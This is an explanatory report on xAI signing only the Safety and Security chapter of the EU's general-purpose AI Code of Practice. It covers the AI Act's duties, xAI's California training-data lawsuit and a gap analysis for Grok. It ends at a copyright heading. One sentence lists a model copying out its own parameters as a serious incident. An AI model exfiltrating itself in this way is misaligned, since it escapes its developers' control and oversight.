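# xAI's signature of only the Safety and Security chapter of the EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

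## The legal duties, the three chapters of the Code and what signing does

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary set of commitments for companies that offer large AI models in the European Union. Thirteen independent experts wrote it, the European Commission published it on 10 July 2025, and it has three chapters: Transparency, Copyright, and Safety and Security. A company that follows the Code can use it to show that it complies with the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The list of signatories on the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* has 21 names, among them OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft. xAI, the developer of the Grok models, appears below the list in a sentence of its own, because it signed only the Safety and Security chapter. (SpaceX, which now owns xAI, renamed it SpaceXAI in 2026.)

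xAI must still follow the AI Act's rules on documentation and copyright, the subjects of the two chapters it did not sign. Those rules bind every company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, whether or not it signs the Code. The Code creates no obligations beyond the Act's, as the European Commission points out in its questions and answers on the Code, but signing it changes how a company proves that it complies.

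### Which models the Act covers

The Act distinguishes AI models from AI systems. A model is the trained component. Adding a user interface and other parts turns it into a system, such as the Grok chatbot. The duties at issue concern the model.

Under Article 3(63), a general-purpose AI model is one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that developers can build into many different products. This definition is hard to apply to borderline cases, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a rule of thumb. A model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP, single arithmetic steps) and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Training a model with a billion parameters takes roughly that much computation. The rule has exceptions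 in both directions. For example, a model that only transcribes speech falls outside even at 10²⁴ FLOP, because it does one narrow task. The guidelines do not bind companies, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

A smaller group of models carries extra duties because they pose what the Act calls systemic risk: large-scale harm, for instance to public health, security or fundamental rights, that is specific to the most capable models and can spread through the many products that rely on them. The Act presumes that a model is this capable once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, a hundred times the first threshold. The Commission can also designate models below the 10²⁵ threshold. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold,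 which can be before training ends. The provider may argue that its model is an exception, but it bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission does not accept safeguards as grounds for an exception.

xAI's signature does not quite settle that Grok belongs to this group. Providers with no such model may sign the Safety and Security chapter too, although the European Commission then expects them to name the models that they are placing under it. Still, the chapter exists for providers of the most advanced models, and the natural reading is that xAI counts itself among them.

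The rules apply to anyone who places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, including American companies such as xAI. A provider from outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it.

### The four duties of every provider

Article 53(1) sets out four duties. In the current text, which the Commission reproduces on its page European Commission's *Article 53*, they are these:

- (a) Technical documentation. The provider draws up a file on the model, covering at least its training and testing process and the results of its evaluation, and keeps it current. The file goes to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and to national authorities when they ask for it.
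- (b) Information for downstream providers, the companies that build the model into their own products. It has to give them a good understanding of what the model can and cannot do, and enable them to meet their own obligations under the Act.
- (c) A copyright policy. EU law lets companies mine lawfully accessible works for text and data unless the rightsholder has objected. The policy must enable the provider to identify and respect such an objection, known as a rights reservation or opt-out, including by state-of-the-art technical means.
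- (d) A public summary of the training content, "sufficiently detailed" and on a template that the AI Office provides.

The four duties have different audiences, which limits what an outsider can check. The file under (a) is for regulators, and the information under (b) is for business customers, with protection for trade secrets. Under (c) the provider must put a policy in place, but the Act does not say that it must publish that policy. Only (d) requires a provider to publish anything. If xAI has published little on the first three, that may reflect a lack of openness, but it does not prove a breach. A missing summary under (d) would be evidence of a breach if the duty already applies to the model in question.

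Providers of genuinely open-source models are exempt from (a) and (b), but not from (c) or (d), and they lose the exemption if the model poses systemic risk. The duties last for the whole life of a model. A provider may write one copyright policy for all its models, but it needs up-to-date documentation for each.

### The extra duties for models with systemic risk

Article 55 adds four more. As the European Commission outlines them in its questions and answers on the guidelines, the provider of a model with systemic risk must

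- evaluate the model with standardised protocols and state-of-the-art tools, which includes adversarial testing, that is, deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at the level of the whole Union;
- track and document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
- protect both the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

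The Commission interprets "serious incident" broadly to include serious cybersecurity breaches, such as the theft of a model's parameters or a model copying out its own parameters.

### Which chapter answers to which duty

The Transparency chapter contains one commitment with three measures. A signatory fills in a Model Documentation Form for each model, supplies the information to the AI Office and downstream providers on request, and keeps the record accurate and secure. A separate 2026 code covers marking AI-generated content so that people can recognise it, and serves Article 50 of the Act.

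The Copyright chapter also has one commitment, with five measures. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a signatory adopts a copyright policy, crawls only content it can lawfully access, obeys machine-readable opt-outs, takes steps against infringing output, and gives rightsholders a contact point for complaints. Doing all of this does not guarantee that a company complies with copyright law, which is for the courts to decide.

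Safety and Security is by far the longest chapter. The Code has twelve commitments, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*, and ten of them are in this chapter. A signatory writes a framework for managing systemic risk, identifies and analyses the risks of each model, uses criteria set in advance to decide whether those risks are acceptable, and sends the AI Office a report on the model before release. Further commitments cover safeguards, security, internal responsibility and incident reporting.

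xAI's signature also covers part of the documentation duty under (a). The documentation file has a second part that only providers of models with systemic risk must complete, and the Transparency chapter (ETO AGORA, *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter*) assigns that part to the Safety and Security chapter. The signature does not cover the general part of the file.

| Duty | Place in the Act | Chapter of the Code | Did xAI sign it? |
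|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation, general part | Art. 53(1)(a), Annex XI section 1 | Transparency | No |
| Technical documentation, part for systemic risk | Art. 53(1)(a), Annex XI section 2 | Safety and Security | Yes |
| Information for downstream providers | Art. 53(1)(b), Annex XII | Transparency | No |
| Copyright policy | Art. 53(1)(c) | Copyright | No |
| Public training-content summary | Art. 53(1)(d) | None: mandatory template | No chapter to sign |
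| Evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | Art. 55(1) | Safety and Security | Yes |

Signing the Transparency chapter does not fulfil the duty in the fifth row, which is to publish a summary of training content. The European Commission describes its template as mandatory and as the "sole guidance" for the summary, and says that the Code addresses other obligations. The template, part of the Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), covers general information about the model and its data, a list of data sources, and how the provider handled matters such as opt-outs and illegal content. xAI has the same duty to publish such a summary as OpenAI and Google, which signed the whole Code.

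### Three ways to show compliance

Article 53(4) gives a provider three routes.

One way providers can show that they comply with the AI Act is to rely on a code of practice. The Commission and the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives, judged the current Code adequate for this purpose on 1 August 2025.

Another option is to comply with a European harmonised standard, a technical standard that Europe's standards bodies draw up at the Commission's request. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission described the Code as a temporary tool until these standards arrive.

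A provider that does neither "shall demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance for assessment by the Commission". This requirement applies to xAI for the general documentation file, the information for downstream providers and the copyright policy.

Under Article 53(4) of the Act, only harmonised standards create a presumption of conformity, which means that regulators must treat a provider as compliant unless they can show otherwise. The presumption applies only as far as the standard covers the duty in question. The wording for codes of practice is weaker, as providers "may rely on" them to demonstrate compliance. The Commission draws the same distinction in its guidelines. Some law-firm summaries say that the Code also creates the presumption, but the text of the Act does not support this. The legal gap between xAI and the full signatories is therefore smaller than it may look,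 since the Code gives none of them a presumption of conformity.

Signing still has significant practical benefits. The Commission focuses its enforcement on whether signatories follow the Code, so they know in advance what it will examine. They can also expect more trust, and the Commission may take their commitments into account when it sets a fine. According to the Commission, a provider that opts out of a chapter loses these benefits "in that respect". xAI can therefore expect to be treated as a signatory on systemic risk but as a non-signatory on documentation and copyright.

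The Commission says companies outside the Code must report their measures to the AI Office and explain how those measures satisfy the Act. It gives the example of a gap analysis, which compares what the company does with each measure in the Code, but a company could make its case in another form. These companies may also face more requests for information, which are formal demands for documents and answers, because the AI Office starts out knowing less about them. Article 53(4) does not require xAI to publish its demonstration of compliance, so the absence of a gap analysis from its website does not show that none exists.

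### The timetable, and where the Grok models fall

The duties of Articles 53 and 55 have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission had no power to enforce them for the first year. For that year, it promised to treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. Its enforcement powers, including fines, began on 2 August 2026. An amendment to the Act that entered into force on 27 July 2026 gave companies more time on high-risk AI systems but did not defer the duties for general-purpose models, according to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*.

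Under Article 111(3), reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111*, providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have longer to comply, until 2 August 2027. The Commission does not ask them to retrain such a model, or to make it unlearn data, where that is impossible or disproportionately burdensome, but they must disclose and justify this in their copyright policy and training summary.

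xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025 and Grok 4 on 9 July 2025. Provided that European customers had access to them before August, both belong to the older group, Grok 4 by little more than three weeks. Grok 4 Fast followed in September 2025 and Grok 4.1 in November. By release date these two fall on the other side of the line, with duties that applied from the day they reached the EU market.

In the Commission's reading, however, a model's deadline depends on its large pre-training run, the long first stage of training that gives it general abilities from a mass of data, rather than on its release date. Anything the same provider develops from that run counts as the same model, even if it is released later under a new name, so the 2027 deadline for an original model also covers its later versions. If xAI made Grok 4.1 by training the base of Grok 4 further, it has until August 2027 to comply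 for Grok 4.1. If it began with a fresh pre-training run, it has had to comply since November 2025. The same test applies to each Grok model of 2026.

This gives a provider some reason to describe a new release as a continuation of an old one, and xAI knows far more than any outsider about which training run produced which release. The AI Office can ask for the training records, but everyone else depends on what xAI chooses to disclose. An outsider therefore has to establish that a later Grok model came from a new run before calling its training summary overdue.

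## What xAI announced, the reasons it gave and the options it had

xAI announced its decision on Thursday 31 July 2025 in a post on X, the social network it owns. The duties for general-purpose models were to begin that Saturday. The Commission had asked existing providers to sign before 1 August, so xAI answered on the last day.

### The statement

*Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, Shah's report for the news agency Reuters, quotes xAI's two-sentence post. In the first sentence, xAI wrote that it "supports AI safety and will be signing" the Code's Safety and Security chapter. In the second, it acknowledged that the AI Act and the Code "have a portion that promotes AI safety", but objected that the other parts contain requirements that are "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and that the copyright provisions "are clearly over-reach".

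xAI directed the first objection at the Act as well as the Code, and the difference between the two matters. If a requirement exists only in the Code, a company can avoid it by not signing. If it is in the Act, staying out of the Code changes only how the company proves that it complies. xAI did not say which requirements it had in mind, and it named no measure from either text. Its copyright objection has the same gap, although it is easier to understand as a complaint about the Code. The Act asks for a policy that identifies and respects opt-outs, which the Code's authors turned into five measures. Whether those measures exceed the law depends on their wording, which xAI did not discuss.

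xAI also left out how it would comply without the two chapters. It mentioned neither trade secrets nor training data. When Reuters asked, outside business hours, whether it would sign the other chapters too, Shah got no reply. Little follows from that silence, since few companies would set out a compliance plan in a social media post. But the two objections are bare assertions, and nobody outside the company can test them until xAI ties them to particular requirements.

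### The options open to a provider

The Code has separate chapters, so a provider in July 2025 could sign all, some or none of them. The European Commission explained the consequences of each choice in its questions and answers on signing.

A provider that signed the whole Code took on all its commitments and got a known way to prove compliance with each duty the Code covers. OpenAI saw the Code as a practical way to meet the EU's rules and expand in the region, according to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). In return, the Commission monitors whether signatories keep their commitments. The good-faith treatment in the first year eases this burden, and a signatory can withdraw at any time. Signing also does not commit a provider to later versions of the Code, which the AI Office will review at least every two years, inviting signatories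 to sign the updated text.

A provider that signed nothing had to show by its own means that it met every duty, including those on systemic risk if they applied. Meta chose this option, saying the Code created legal uncertainties and went far beyond the Act. Besides asking such companies for more information, the AI Office may ask more often for access to evaluate their models at any stage of the models' lives. It also expects to need more detail about modifications.

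xAI took the middle course. It gave up the Code's benefits on documentation and copyright but kept them for systemic risk, probably the area where building a case from nothing would be hardest. On workload alone this is an odd choice, because xAI accepted the heaviest chapter and turned down the two lightest. It makes more sense if the company objected to what those two chapters require of it, whatever the effort involved. That is a guess, but one that fits the word "over-reach".

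There is a good case for signing only one chapter. If a company does not intend to follow a chapter, leaving it unsigned is more honest than signing and ignoring it, and the regulator learns more from an open refusal. The decision is also easy to revise, because the Commission set no deadline for signing and xAI could add the other chapters, or withdraw from the one it signed, at any time.

The drawback of signing only the Safety and Security chapter is that the AI Office can check xAI against the code only on safety. On documentation and copyright, it has to work out what xAI does instead and whether that is enough. Each new or updated Grok model can raise questions about what has changed, and these matter more now that the Commission can impose fines.

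### Google signed with similar reservations

Google announced its decision a day before xAI and signed the whole Code despite its concerns. Stieffatre covered both announcements in *Google and xAI announce they will adhere to AI Code of Practice*. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, wrote that the company remained concerned that the Act and the Code could slow the development and use of AI in Europe. He cited as examples departures from EU copyright law, steps that delay approvals, and requirements that expose trade secrets.

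Both companies objected to the treatment of copyright and thought the rules could hold back innovation. Google was more cautious. Walker acknowledged that the final text had moved closer to Europe's economic goals, and he wrote that its requirements "could" do harm, whereas xAI described the harm as a fact. He was also slightly more specific, since he mentioned trade secrets.

A company with much the same complaints decided that it could accept the Copyright chapter, which weakens any suggestion that xAI's objections left it no choice. xAI was not necessarily wrong to refuse, because the two companies may differ in how they collect data and in what they would have to change. Neither published these details when it announced its decision.

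### xAI's case against a data-disclosure law in California

xAI explained its objection to disclosing training data much more fully five months later, in a lawsuit. California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013) obliges developers of generative AI to describe their training data on their websites. On 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect, xAI sued the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to stop him enforcing it.

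This suit is only indirect evidence of xAI's motive in July 2025, because xAI's lawyers were writing for an American judge about an American statute and chose arguments that the US Constitution supports. The suit still shows how the company thinks about revealing its data, and the EU's training-content summary covers similar information.

AB 2013 calls for a "high-level summary" of the datasets, covering at least twelve topics. These include

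- the sources or owners of the data;
- the number of data points, for which a range will do;
- whether the data contain copyrighted works or personal information;
- whether the developer bought or licensed them;
- how the developer cleaned or modified them.

The law reaches back to systems released since January 2022.

In January 2026 xAI asked the court for a preliminary injunction, an order that would have suspended enforcement against it while the case ran. *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) argues that details of training data should stay secret because a model's quality depends heavily on data that rivals do not have. It uses legal data as an example. Many developers would collect material from court websites, but one that also used a less obvious source, or assembled a set of briefs on common legal questions, would have an advantage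 until its competitors learned where the data came from. According to xAI, knowing the size of its datasets would help rivals see what they lacked, and knowing how it cleans its data would show them which data it considers most useful. xAI also argues that even a mixture of public sources can be a trade secret if the combination is new.

The Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use without compensation, and the Supreme Court has treated trade secrets as property under the clause. xAI argues that forced publication destroys this property outright, because a secret has value only while others do not know it, and that California offers nothing in return. The company says it protects the information with confidentiality terms for all staff and access limited by role and time. It adds that it began building models in early 2023, before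 California's legislators introduced the bill, and could not have expected the state to demand these details. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, doubts that the suit as a whole will succeed but agrees that the law's retroactive reach could strengthen the takings claim.

The second claim rests on the First Amendment, which protects a speaker's right to stay silent, even about facts. xAI argues that AB 2013 dictates the content of its speech, so the court should apply strict scrutiny, the hardest test for a law to pass. It also argues that the law discriminates between viewpoints, because the law exempts systems for security, aircraft and national defence, and because the legislative record lists identifying bias as one aim.

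xAI says that even under a milder test, the law does not serve its stated purpose of informing consumers. It argues that people judge a model by how well it performs, that xAI already publishes test results in its model cards, and that only competitors have the expertise to exploit a list of datasets. The company also complains that the law is too vague to follow, since a "high-level summary" might mean 100 words or 100 pages.

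Judge Jesus Bernal denied the injunction on 4 March 2026. He rejected the state's argument that xAI had no standing to sue (PPC Land, *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*, 2026). The company had published a limited disclosure on 30 December and clearly did not want to disclose more, so it faced a credible risk of enforcement.

The judge accepted that datasets could in theory qualify as trade secrets, but xAI had argued in generalities about the industry. It had not alleged that its datasets were unique, that they were much larger or smaller than its competitors', or that its cleaning methods were unusual. It had also conceded that many AI companies' datasets overlap.

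Asking a court to protect a secret is difficult because the company has to describe it. But xAI itself cites a case against OpenAI in which the court issued an order protecting training data from disclosure, so xAI seems to have had a way to give the judge specifics without revealing them to rivals.

The free-speech claim came closer. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces much of this part of the order. Judge Bernal treated the disclosures as commercial speech, which gets less protection, because they inform people choosing between products. Under the *Central Hudson* test, which he applied, the state must show that the law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary. He thought it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could learn anything useful from information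 about training data. A buyer might, for example, want to know whether a model was trained on certain medical data. The passage about bias that xAI relied on came from a trade union federation that supported the bill, and the judge found nothing in the statute aimed at models' output.

He nevertheless saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win on free speech once both sides had produced more evidence, though an injunction requires more than that. He was also not persuaded that the law was too vague, partly because xAI used the word "dataset" with ease throughout its own complaint.

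The most awkward fact for xAI is that OpenAI and Anthropic complied with AB 2013, posting disclosures without suing. Sokhansanj describes both disclosures as general, especially OpenAI's. If California accepts summaries that general, it is hard to argue that complying reveals anything valuable. But the state had issued no guidance when he wrote, and xAI said it feared California would find xAI's own short disclosure insufficient.

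xAI's claim that only competitors benefit also looks too strong. Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026), in *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, compare the summary to an ingredient label. They point out that researchers discovered child sexual abuse material in a widely used image dataset only because they could look inside it. In that case the people who made use of the information were neither customers nor rivals. It is an imperfect example, since a high-level summary would not have let anyone inspect the images, but it could at least have told researchers which models had used the dataset.

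xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. In its May 2026 brief, the company called the ruling "flawed from top to bottom" (Moreno, 2026, *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*). California replied in July that the law advances an important interest in transparency. The court heard argument on 18 November. The judges appeared sceptical of xAI's case and cited their court's recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate (Atkins, 2026, *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*). They had published no decision by 28 November (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). A ruling for xAI could weaken other American transparency laws, but it would not change the company's duties in the EU, where the US Constitution does not apply.

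### How far the California case explains the European choice

The argument for secrecy applies most directly to the EU's rule on publishing a summary of training content. But no chapter of the code covers that summary, so the argument cannot explain why xAI left two chapters unsigned.

The argument is much weaker against the Transparency chapter, which xAI did refuse to sign, because the documentation that chapter requires is not published and the AI Act protects trade secrets in it. xAI has complained that AB 2013 gives companies no way to mark information as confidential. Sokhansanj similarly argues that, under American laws, companies have less reason to claim that the state has taken their secrets when they report to regulators or may redact what they publish. xAI may still not trust a regulator with such information, or may object to the work involved, but it has not said so publicly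 in either dispute.

The lawsuit over AB 2013 explains almost nothing about why xAI called the Code's copyright chapter over-reach. AB 2013 requires developers to disclose whether their training data include protected works, but it does not require them to respect opt-outs or prevent infringing output, which are the kinds of measures in the chapter.

More broadly, xAI may oppose most AI regulation but make an exception for safety, which would match the first sentence of its post. In April 2026 it also sued to block Colorado's AI Act on constitutional grounds (Simpson, 2026, *xAI v. Bonta*). The evidence does not show which explanation is right.

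## Meeting the documentation duties without the Transparency chapter

xAI still has to keep a technical file on each Grok model and give its business customers enough information to build on them. Because it did not sign the Transparency chapter, it has to choose how to do this and persuade the AI Office that its way is good enough.

### The procedure outside a chapter

Under the procedure in the European Commission's questions and answers, xAI chooses its own measures, reports them to the AI Office, explains how they satisfy the Act, and responds to any requests for information or for access to the model. The Model Documentation Form, the template that comes with the Transparency chapter, is public, so xAI could fill it in for every Grok model and submit it without signing that chapter. It could also submit its own engineering records, provided that they contain what the Act requires. The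 Commission's answers include no template or deadline for the report, and no test for whether a measure is adequate.

If xAI makes its case through a gap analysis, the most important part is explaining why its own practice still meets the legal duty where it departs from the Code. The Code goes further than the Act in places, and a provider that skips one of these extra measures departs from the Code without breaching the Act.

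Under Article 91 of the Act, the AI Office can request information from signatories as well as non-signatories. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required and set a deadline. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer.

### What the law requires in the file

Two annexes to the Act list the contents of the documentation. Annex XI covers the file for regulators, in as much detail as suits the size and risk profile of the model. Its first section, the part that xAI's signature does not cover, starts with a general description: the model's intended tasks, the kinds of system it can go into, the acceptable use policy, the release date, methods of distribution, architecture, number of parameters, formats of input and output, and licence. It then requires more detail on

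- the technical means that others need to integrate the model;
- the design of the model and its training, with the main choices and the reasons for them;
- the data for training, testing and validation, including their type, origin and quantity, how the provider obtained and cleaned them, and how it looked for unsuitable sources and biases;
- the computing resources and the training time;
- known or estimated energy consumption.

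Annex XII, which lists the information for downstream providers, is shorter. It repeats the general description, including the number of parameters, and adds the maximum size of inputs and outputs, the software and hardware that the model works with, and the type, origin and curation of the training data. It leaves out compute, training time and energy use, so downstream providers are entitled to less information than the regulator.

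### What the Transparency chapter adds

The chapter, which the European Commission published with the Form attached, has three measures.

Under Measure 1.1, a signatory has its documentation ready when it places a model on the market and updates it when something relevant changes. It keeps earlier versions until ten years after the model's release. Using the Form is optional. The Form shows whether each item is for the AI Office, national authorities or downstream providers, and the level of detail often differs between them. For instance, the AI Office would get the number of parameters to two significant figures, while downstream providers would get only one of several ranges, the highest being "more than a trillion".

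Under Measure 1.2, a signatory publishes contact details through which the AI Office and downstream providers can request documentation. Downstream providers should receive the items meant for them without asking. If they need more, either to understand the model or to comply with the Act themselves, the signatory has at most 14 days to respond, except in exceptional circumstances. The AI Office sets the time limit for its own requests. It may ask only for items it strictly needs at the time, and Article 78 of the Act obliges it to protect trade secrets.

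Under Measure 1.3, a signatory checks the quality of its documentation, keeps it as evidence of compliance and protects it against accidental changes.

The chapter encourages signatories to consider publishing their documentation but does not require it. A company could therefore follow all three measures and publish nothing under them except its contact details.

### The charge that the chapter harms innovation

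xAI's complaint about innovation is a reason to refuse the chapter only if the harmful requirements come from the chapter. Most of them do not.

| Subject | Required by the Act | Added by the chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture, parameters, formats, licence | Annexes XI and XII | Little; a range of parameters is enough for customers |
| Origin, quantity and cleaning of data | Annex XI; Annex XII except quantity | Set precision for the figures |
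| Compute, training time, energy | Annex XI | Set precision; a benchmark of the computation used in operation |
| Answers to the AI Office | Article 91 | Almost nothing |
| Answers to customers | Article 53(1)(b), with no time limit | 14-day limit; public contact details |
| Record-keeping | Article 53(1)(a), an up-to-date file; Article 54, a copy for ten years | Earlier versions as well; quality checks |

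The ten-year rule is partly in the Act already, since Article 54 obliges the EU representative of a foreign provider such as xAI to keep a copy of the Annex XI file for that long. What the chapter adds to the Act is mostly administrative. The Form has a few fields of its own, such as evidence that a copy of the model is authentic. Its recommended lengths for written answers add up to about 3,000 words per model, whereas xAI's own card for Grok 4.6 is 40 pages long. The extra work may be a nuisance, but it seems unlikely to do profound harm.

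The charge is stronger against the Act itself. Annex XII entitles customers to learn how a provider curated its training data, and xAI argued in the California case that disclosing its cleaning methods would show competitors which data it values. Google is both a customer and a competitor, since it offers Grok 4.6 on its cloud platform and develops its own models (Google Cloud, *Grok 4.6*). However, Article 53(1)(b) protects trade secrets, and the Form requires only a general description of the cleaning.

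Limiting legal exposure is a more sensible reason to stay out, though it has little to do with innovation. A signatory that takes three weeks to answer a customer has broken a specific commitment, while a company outside the chapter only has to meet the Act's vaguer standard that customers get a good understanding of the model.

### A gap analysis for Grok

An outsider can attempt only a rough gap analysis, because xAI's public documents serve other purposes. They are mainly model cards, which describe a model and report test results.

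xAI's record with model cards is uneven. Grok 4 came out without one (Nolan, *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, 2025). xAI later wrote one, which its *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) refers to. The Grok 4.1 card and xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) focus on safety topics such as malicious use, so they mainly concern the chapter that xAI signed. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) is dated 14 July, six days after the launch reported in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), for the next model, is dated 12 August, the day xAI placed that model on the EU market. This card covers much more than safety, so Grok 4.6 is the fairest model for testing whether xAI meets the documentation duties.

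The model's duties have also probably begun. According to the card, its pre-training data go up to January 2026, which suggests that pre-training was not finished by August 2025 and that the model therefore does not qualify for the extension until 2027. This is not conclusive, since xAI could have continued an older run with newer data.

| Measure | What the Code requires | What xAI publishes | What outsiders cannot see |
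|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Documentation | Every item on the Form, ready at release and kept current | Channels, formats, use policy, approximate size, outline of training, broad types of data | Architecture, compute, training time, energy; whether a complete internal file exists |
| 1.2 Requests | Public contact for requests; customers' items without asking; further answers in 14 days | Model card, developer documentation, a postal address and an EU representative | What customers receive privately; how fast xAI answers; what it has sent the AI Office |
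| 1.3 Quality and security | Checked, preserved and protected records | Change log in the card | Internal checks; whether xAI keeps old versions |

A reader could fill in a good part of the Form for Measure 1.1 from public sources. SpaceXAI lists the ways to get Grok 4.6, including xAI's own programming interface, add-ins for Microsoft Office and the coding tool Cursor. The model takes text and images and produces text. The card refers to an acceptable use policy and warns against letting the model make high-stakes decisions alone in fields such as medicine and law. It places Grok 4.6 in a "1.5T-scale" family, which presumably means 1.5 trillion parameters. If so, xAI has told the public more about the model's size than a signatory would have to tell its customers.

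The card also outlines the training. xAI pre-trained the model on public data, internally generated data and data it had secured rights to, then trained it further on material that included anonymised records of work in Cursor. It then used examples generated by Grok 4.5 models, and reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. The public summary of training data adds the EU release date and rough quantities of data. Google Cloud lists the maximum input on its own service as a context length of 524,288 tokens (units of text, often parts of words).

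The outline contains no figures for compute, training time or energy. A full signatory could also leave these out, because the Form assigns them only to authorities. Two other omissions concern customers. The card's account of the model's development does not describe the architecture, a field for which the Form recommends only 20 words. xAI's public description of its data curation mentions little beyond filtering, removing duplicates and automated checks. The company may tell customers more in private.

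The card gives customers dozens of test results, which the Form has no field for. Some are unflattering, such as those on Terminal-Bench 3.0, a set of difficult command-line tasks, where Grok 4.6 completed 26.0% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 completed 43.5%. Results like these help customers understand what a model cannot do, which is a stated aim of Article 53(1)(b).

**Measure 1.2.** The summary of training data gives xAI's address in Palo Alto and the name of a representative in Tallinn, but does not present either as the contact for requests about documentation. The *xAI Transparency Report*, a 2025 assessment of Grok 3 by Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models, found that the developer documentation had a log of new features but no guidance on responsible use for companies building on the model. xAI may have added some since. Only customers know what their contracts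 entitle them to and whether xAI answers their requests within 14 days.

**Measure 1.3.** The card's changelog shows some version control. It lists corrections that xAI made on 17 August, five days after the card's original date, to its results on four tests. But the card and the summary of training data, both dated 12 August, give different legal names for the company. The card describes SpaceXAI as a trading name of XAI LLC, while the summary names the provider as SpacexAI LLC, formerly xAI LLC. The legal name is one of the first items on the Form. The error is minor, but a routine quality check should have caught it.

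None of this proves a breach, since xAI does not have to publish any of the missing items. Stronger evidence would be a customer who asked for Annex XII information and did not get it, or a Commission finding that the file was incomplete.

### Stanford's Transparency Index

The best-known outside measure of xAI's openness is the Foundation Model Transparency Index. Its third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 one-point indicators. Of these, 34 cover what goes into a model, such as data and compute, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover its use afterwards. Two researchers scored every indicator separately, agreed 89.4% of the time, and settled the rest by discussion. Seven companies submitted reports on themselves. For xAI and five others, the team collected public information with help from an AI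 agent. Every company then had a week to respond to its draft scores.

xAI scored 14, level with the image-generation company Midjourney at the bottom of the table. The average was 41. Companies that signed the whole Code were spread across the range:

- IBM scored 95, the highest result in the Index's history.
- Anthropic, Google, Amazon and OpenAI were in a middle group that averaged 36, together with three companies outside the Code, among them Meta.
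- The French company Mistral was in the bottom group with xAI and Midjourney, which averaged 15.

Overall, signatories did slightly better than non-signatories, mostly because they disclosed more about how customers may use their models. The Code is unlikely to have caused the difference, because the companies and the researchers prepared the initial reports in May and June 2025, before the Commission published the Code.

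In the Index's detailed scores, Stanford CRFM gave xAI one point out of 34 for what goes into a model, because xAI had disclosed that it owns the computing cluster. xAI scored zero on data sources, data cleaning, the amount of compute, training time and energy. Annex XI lists all of these, but most are for the authorities, so a company could score zero here and still have a complete file. The Index measures openness to the public, which the documentation duties do not require.

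The indicators on basic model information, such as size and architecture, are closer to what customers should receive. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave xAI zero on those too, along with Amazon, Google, Mistral and OpenAI. On this point, xAI disclosed no less than several companies that accepted the Transparency chapter.

xAI may have scored low partly because it did not submit a report, since companies that did scored considerably higher. That cannot be the whole explanation, because OpenAI submitted a report and Anthropic did not, yet Anthropic disclosed almost everything that OpenAI did and more.

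Rishi Bommasani, who co-wrote the Index, was also vice-chair of the working group behind the Transparency chapter. Anyone can check the scoring against the published reasons, so his dual role is no ground for dismissing the result. But the Index and the chapter reflect similar ideas about what companies should disclose, so a low score on the Index is weak evidence that the chapter is right.

A bigger limitation is the Index's age, since it assessed Grok 3, xAI's leading model in May 2025. xAI's risk management framework was then only a draft for future models, so xAI got no credit for listing risks. *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, summarized the result by saying that xAI and Midjourney share "no information" about their data, their risks or their steps to reduce them. This was a little too strong even then, because xAI had earned a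 point for describing protections such as input and output filters. It is clearly out of date now that xAI has published safety results and a summary of its training data.

Stanford's page for the Index lists no edition after December 2025, so xAI has no score for Grok 4.5 or Grok 4.6. Under the same indicators, the newer documents would probably earn points for naming the ways xAI acquires data and for reporting safety tests. The Grok 4.6 card's account of training gives no compute or energy figures that would earn points.

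## Meeting the copyright duty without the Copyright chapter

xAI writes most of its model documentation for regulators and customers. The copyright duty concerns a much larger group: anyone whose text, images, music or code is on the internet, where xAI collects much of its training data. The policy that Article 53(1)(c) requires must cover related rights too, such as those of performers and record producers, as well as opt-outs.

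### The exception for text and data mining

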